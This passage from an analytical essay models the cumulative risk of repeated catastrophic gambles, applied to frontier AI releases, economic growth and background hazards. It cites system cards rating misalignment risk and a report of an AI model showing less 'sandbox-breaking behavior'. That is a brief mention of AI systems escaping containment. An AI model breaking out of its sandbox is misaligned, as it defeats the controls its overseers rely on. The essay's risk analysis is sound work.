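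Their warning about evidence is more useful. They compare past survival with a game of Russian roulette, in which surviving earlier rounds doesn't make the gun safe. In the five-rule illustration, society has a 36% chance of surviving 20 rounds, so 20 successes would be weak evidence of whether the risk was 5% or zero. At a 5% risk per round, the chance of an unbroken run of successes would fall below 5% only after 59 rounds. At a 0.1% risk, that would take almost 3,000 rounds.

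### Limits for each month and ratings for each release

A limit on the risk of each round doesn't limit the total risk. Under the 1% monthly ceiling in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a company that stayed at the ceiling would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and a 45% chance within five. A regulator who wanted to limit the total risk would also have to limit how long companies could keep taking it, or lower the monthly ceiling over time.

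Releases of frontier AI models resemble the rounds in the illustration only loosely. Gan separates the hazard of advancing to a more capable model, which arises once per step, from the hazard of operating a model, which continues every month. The illustration includes only the first. Successive models also share designs and safeguards, so their risks are unlikely to be independent. Still, developers do assess risk release by release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as low rather than very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, gives the same rating, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports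 another low rating in November. The summaries of risk in the two cards set no limit on the total across releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses several existing models together, but this does not in itself limit the risk that future models may add. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), finds that developers' frameworks tend to accept risks one at a time and often have no explicit criteria for the total. If the risks were independent, ten releases rated low would carry a total risk of about 1% if "low" meant 0.1% each, and almost 10% if it meant 1%.

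## What makes the penalty on repeated gambles smaller?

In the five-rule illustration, humanity has a 36% chance of surviving 20 rounds. That figure assumes that the risk never falls, the rounds are independent, humanity would be safe if it declined to gamble, and ruin is total. Changing any of these assumptions can reduce the penalty on repeated gambles, although dependence between rounds can also increase it.

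### A risk that falls quickly enough

Humanity has a positive chance of surviving an endless series of gambles only if the risks add up to a finite total. Suppose, for example, that the first round carries a 5% risk and later risks follow one of three patterns.

| Risk in round k | Survival after 20 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 1 million rounds | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 36% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0% |
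| 5% divided by k | 83% | 69% | 49% | 0% |
| Half the previous risk | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The halving risks never add up to more than 10%, however many rounds there are. In the middle row each risk is also smaller than the last, but the total grows without limit, so ruin is certain eventually. However, the chance of survival would fall to 10% only after about 5 × 10¹⁹ rounds, so the outcome over infinitely many rounds can be a poor guide to any period a planner cares about.

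Falling risk also changes when planners stop. With a curvature of 2, the planner in the five-rule illustration takes one round if the risk stays at 5%, takes four if the risk in round k is 5%/k, and never stops if the risk halves each round. The total risk is about 10% in both of the last two cases.

### Why wealth might reduce the hazard

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. In their main model, where society can buy safety by consuming less, a planner gives up consumption until the last 1% sacrificed costs as much welfare as it saves. The cost is proportional to C × u′(C), or C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. The saving is proportional to the hazard δ times the continuation value V. The best policy therefore keeps

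δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × V)

where β is the percentage fall in the hazard from a 1% cut in consumption.

If the curvature γ is above 1, utility has an upper bound, so V levels off while consumption keeps growing. With a curvature of 2, each doubling of consumption halves the hazard once V has levelled off. The total hazard is finite, so humanity may survive for ever. If the curvature is 1, V grows steadily and the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is the 5%/k pattern, so the probability of permanent survival is zero. If the curvature is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level.

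While society is poor, the planner makes no sacrifice and the hazard rises with technology, but later the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve for pollution in work such as Stokey's. Their simulation starts in 1949 and assumes a curvature of 1.5 and technology growth of 2% a year. In it, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of permanent survival from now on is 65%.

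The 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take today's hazard from a figure Nicholas Stern used in his work on climate change, and they chose some of the other values to make the curve easy to see. With their parameters, the long-run formulas imply that the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year and consumption grows by 0.8% a year. Consumption doesn't grow faster because safety absorbs more than half of the growth that technology makes possible.

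### What faster growth does to the total risk

In this model, the danger comes from living with a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Faster growth reduces the time spent at each dangerous level. Suppose humanity faces a 0.5% chance of ruin each year until it reaches safety. If that takes 50 years, the chance of survival is 78%. If growth is twice as fast and it takes 25 years, the chance is 88%. Stopping growth halfway would leave the yearly risk in place forever and make eventual ruin certain.

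Faster growth also helps when policy responds to it, because people who expect a more valuable future have more to lose and are willing to spend more on safety now. Even without this response, jumping ten years ahead in the simulation would raise the chance of permanent survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Very slow growth is almost as bad as stagnation, because with the simulation's parameters, permanent survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time.

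The rounds in the five-rule illustration carry a different danger, transition risk, which comes from developing a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the annual hazard from development rise with its speed raised to a power ζ. If policy is fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1), because each year is more dangerous but there are half as many of them. For 20 rounds at a 5% risk each, the effect on survival would be:

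| Value of ζ | Survival at the original speed | Survival at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 48% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 23% |

Jones's AI models implicitly set ζ to 1, so hurrying through a given series of steps neither helps nor harms survival. Policy responses can make speed safer. Once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's parameters. But this result depends on one safety measure being able to protect against several experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. It would not apply to safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. When all the risk comes from development, stopping it completely is still the safest choice.

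In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, interprets the paper to mean that caution should steer growth rather than slow it. But according to a passage it quotes from the paper, faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate can then be finite.

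When ζ is 2, slowing down can reduce the total risk, up to a point. Suppose safety is 20 steps away. Until then, existing dangers carry a hazard of 0.1% a year, and each step adds 0.4% times the number of steps taken per year. At one step a year, the total hazard is 20 × (0.1% + 0.4%), or 10%. At one step every two years, it is 20 × (0.2% + 0.2%), or 8%. At one step every four years, it is 10% again, and if the steps stop, the existing dangers eventually cause ruin.

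### When the safety response fails

These results about growth apply when everything that affects the hazard speeds up, but AI development could speed up dangerous technologies without speeding up protection. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while safety measures, improving at their own pace, divide it by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of permanent survival is about 14%. If an acceleration raises k to 1.5, the total hazard becomes infinite and the chance of permanent survival falls to zero.

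Their main model also assumes that a planner chooses the best policy. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could prevent the decline in risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal. In the first version of the paper, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises strongly with the scale of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

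According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considered that version the best argument that today's danger is temporary, but further objected that it made consumption the source of risk, when technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers him, because in it technology itself raises the hazard. The newer model still requires that society could always reduce the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on protection, and nobody knows whether that is true of advanced AI.

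### Risks that share a cause

The 36% figure comes from treating each round as an independent draw. Suppose instead that the technology has a 5% chance of being deadly at first use and is otherwise harmless. The chance of surviving 20 rounds is then 95%. The table, also illustrative, compares this case with three others that begin with a 5% risk.

| How the risks are related | Chance of surviving 20 rounds | Risk in the next round after 10 successes |
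|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% risks | 36% | 5% |
| Even odds that every round carries a 10% risk or none does | 56% | 2.6% |
| 5% chance that the technology is deadly at first use | 95% | 0% |
| Exactly one of the 20 rounds is deadly | 0% | 10% |

An average risk per round therefore says little about a long series unless the analyst also knows how the rounds are related. Uncertainty about a constant hazard always makes average survival higher than it would be if the hazard were known to equal its average, because the safest possibilities supply most of the surviving histories. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), a study of software agents that learn from rewards, describes a result by Sozou for hazards that follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are more likely than large ones. If the mean hazard is k, average survival is

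S(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

If the hazard is uncertain, with a mean of 5% a round, the chance of surviving 20 rounds is 50%, compared with 37% for a known hazard of 5%. The chance of surviving 100 rounds is 17% instead of 0.7%. Survival still approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. If the hazard is constant but unknown, the chance of surviving for ever equals the probability that the hazard is exactly zero.

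Shared causes also make the first round more attractive. If the technology can kill only at first use, later rounds carry no risk once the first succeeds. With a curvature of 2, utility can then rise from 6 towards its ceiling of 7, so the planner would accept a first-use risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or 14%, compared with 5.3% when the risks are independent.

### What survival teaches

In the second row of the table, society begins with even odds that the technology is dangerous. After 20 successes, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

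0.9²⁰ / (1 + 0.9²⁰) ≈ 11%

and the estimated risk of the next round falls from 5% to 1.1%. The technology has not become safer. Society has learned that it probably was safe all along, and a planner who kept using the original 5% would be too cautious.

In the last row, by contrast, every success brings the deadly round closer, and after 19 successes the next round is certain to kill everyone. A series of increasingly capable AI systems could resemble this case if the danger appears only above some unknown level of capability. Success with weaker systems would then show that they were below that level, but not that the next system was safe. Many repetitions of the same task by the same system provide better evidence about that task than a few successes by different systems provide about their successors.

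People who estimated the risk of a catastrophe from their own past would also put it too low, because they can only observe a history that humanity survived. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model in which a catastrophe has probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q. If P is 50% and Q is 10%, a catastrophe occurs in half of all histories but in only 9% of those with survivors.

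This bias doesn't cancel the earlier update. A planner who set the odds before the first round can still reason that humanity reaches round 20 much more often if the technology is safe. But the planner can't estimate the risk by counting past disasters that killed everyone, because that count is zero in every history that anyone can examine. Near misses and accidents that kill only some people are more informative because survivors can observe them.

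For some natural dangers, researchers can get around the problem with other evidence. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers cosmic events that would sterilise planets. If such events were common, intelligent species would usually appear early in the history of planet formation, before a catastrophe could reach them. Earth formed relatively late, which implies that such events strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Researchers have no comparable set of planets on which to test a new AI system.

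### Dangers that remain without AI

Refusing an AI system leaves nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers in place, so the relevant comparison is between the survival curves with and without AI. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, proposes a similar test in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He wants governments to ask how each new technology affects the hazard rate as well as output.

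Leigh cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century. Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of this to unaligned AI, which leaves just under 7 for all other dangers, including about 3 for engineered pandemics. Suppose society can either refuse AI and face the other dangers at that rate forever, or accept a single 10% risk from AI, which then removes all the other dangers if society survives. Accepting AI would lower the chance of survival at first but raise it after about 150 years. If AI removed only half of the other risk, this would take about 300 years.

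The gamble breaks even later than the date when the curves cross, because the chance of survival is lower with AI in every year before they cross. Even if AI removed every other danger, a planner who counted expected years of survival without discounting would have to look more than 300 years ahead for AI to come out better. Ord's numbers are personal judgments, and the assumption that AI would end all other dangers is extremely generous.

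The penalty also depends heavily on the size of the remaining danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the hazard from natural causes is less than one in 870,000 a year. If those were the only other dangers, an AI system with a 5% risk would need at least 45,000 years to make up for that risk, even if it removed them completely. The argument that society must gamble because doing nothing is dangerous therefore depends mostly on human-made dangers.

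Waiting is a third possibility. With the same figures from Ord, a ten-year delay exposes humanity to a risk of about 0.7% from other dangers. The delay still improves the chance of survival if safety research during that time reduces the risk from AI from 10% to below 9.4%. This calculation leaves out people who would die during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured. Preventing such deaths is the kind of benefit that raised the acceptable risk so much in Jones's results on mortality.

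Extinction also destroys less expected future when background risk is higher. With a hazard of 1% a year from other causes, humanity can expect to last 100 years, so a 5% chance of immediate extinction removes five expected years. With a hazard of 0.1%, it removes 50. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that many estimates exaggerate the value of reducing one risk because they ignore the others. For the same reason, high background risk makes a gamble easier to justify if its benefits arrive soon, but not if they are spread over the whole future. This is why the additive planner's cutoff in the one-off AI gamble stayed at 40% whatever the background hazard.

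In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh says that a society that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has made a much less impressive bargain than the national accounts suggest. With the earlier utility function, 7 − 1/c, doubling consumption from 1 to 2 raises utility from 6 to 6.5. The table shows the value of the future before and after such a bargain, at a discount rate of 1% a year.

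| Hazard before and after | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year, then 0.02% | 594 | 637 |
| 0.1% a year, then 0.2% | 545 | 542 |
| 1% a year, then 2% | 300 | 217 |

The trade is good when the hazard is very low, slightly bad at the level Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for today, and very bad when the hazard is high.

Growth can reduce some hazards too. Leigh's examples are asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have become less threatening as richer societies have improved detection. But he expects markets to favour dangerous capabilities over protection, because companies keep much of the profit from a capable system while the benefits of safety go to everyone. Growth may therefore improve safety less in practice than it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

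### When ruin is only partial

Some disasters leave survivors who can rebuild. For example, a gamble might multiply consumption by 1.5 with 95% probability and otherwise cause a loss. The table shows the gamble's long-run growth rate under the log-growth rule, and its expected utility after one round for the two utility functions from the five-rule illustration. A planner who maximises expected utility accepts the gamble if its expected utility is above 6.

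| Loss if the gamble fails | Long-run growth per round | Expected utility, γ = 1 | Expected utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of consumption | 31% | 6.27 | 5.87 |
| 99% | 17% | 6.15 | 1.37 |
| 99.9% | 4% | 6.04 | −43.6 |
| 99.99% | −7% | 5.92 | −494 |
| Extinction | Minus infinity | 6.09 | 6.02 |

The log-growth rule's penalty is again infinite only for a total loss. Under the rule, this gamble is still worth taking when failure means a 99.9% loss, because about 17 later successes would make up for it. The gamble breaks even at a loss of about 99.95%.

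The planner with a curvature of 2, by contrast, accepts a 5% chance of extinction but refuses a 5% chance of losing 90% of consumption, because the formula gives life at a tenth of today's consumption a utility of −3, which is worse than death. Few people would agree with that ranking, and the estimates behind the formula come from the choices of much richer people. Modellers who apply it to the collapse of civilisation should therefore check what it implies about extreme poverty. Otherwise, they could end up recommending a risk of everyone's death to avoid leaving some people alive but poor.

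### Distance from the point of no return

Ruin can also begin while wealth is well above zero. A business may close when its funds fall below a minimum, and a damaged society might lose the ability to recover. In *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) study a gambler who has to stop if wealth falls to a threshold L and then keeps only a smaller sum S. The gambler stakes the same share of wealth in every round, chosen to maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth.

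In Zhang and colleagues' main example, the gambler wins or loses the amount staked, with a 55% chance of winning. Without a threshold, the log-growth rule recommends staking 10% of wealth. With a threshold, the best stake is far smaller when the gambler starts near it, and approaches 10% as the gambler starts farther away. They prove that if wealth changes continuously and can reach the threshold in the time available, the best stake is always smaller than the log-growth rule recommends.

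Their formulas also give the best stake for a very long game. The table also includes the probability of ever reaching the threshold, calculated from the same formulas. In this continuous version, the log-growth rule's stake is 10.1%.

| Starting wealth | Best stake | Chance of reaching the threshold | Chance with the log-growth rule's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times the threshold | 6.8% | 14% | 37% |
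| 7.4 times the threshold | 8.3% | 6% | 14% |

Someone who didn't know about the threshold would conclude that the first gambler dislikes risk more than the second, although both have the same goal and face the same odds.

The best stake also depends on the length of the game. If hitting the threshold causes a large loss, the best stake first falls as the game gets longer, because there are more chances to reach the threshold. It then partly recovers, because the loss is fixed and happens only once, while the gains from growth keep accumulating. In a long enough game, the size of the loss no longer affects the best stake.

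Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which a threshold encourages risk. Suppose the gambler has 105, and anyone who falls below a threshold of 100 is left with 90. Losing a 22% stake would reduce the gambler's wealth to about 82, but the rule raises it to 90. Because the rule limits large losses, the best stake can exceed 10%. This happens only if a single loss can take wealth below the threshold by more than the penalty for crossing it.

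None of these results removes the infinite penalty for extinction, because S is always above zero. As S approaches zero, the penalty for reaching the threshold grows without limit, and the best stake in the continuous model falls to zero for a game of any fixed length. The model also assumes that the gambler knows where the threshold is and can't change the stake along the way. A society might not know how close it is to collapse, but it could become more careful after a loss.

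In Zhang and colleagues' model, wealth buffers a gambler against losses, so richer gamblers can take more risk, whereas in Jones's model richer people should accept less. The buffer matters for an AI disaster that damages the economy in stages, but it does not protect against a system that could kill everyone at once.
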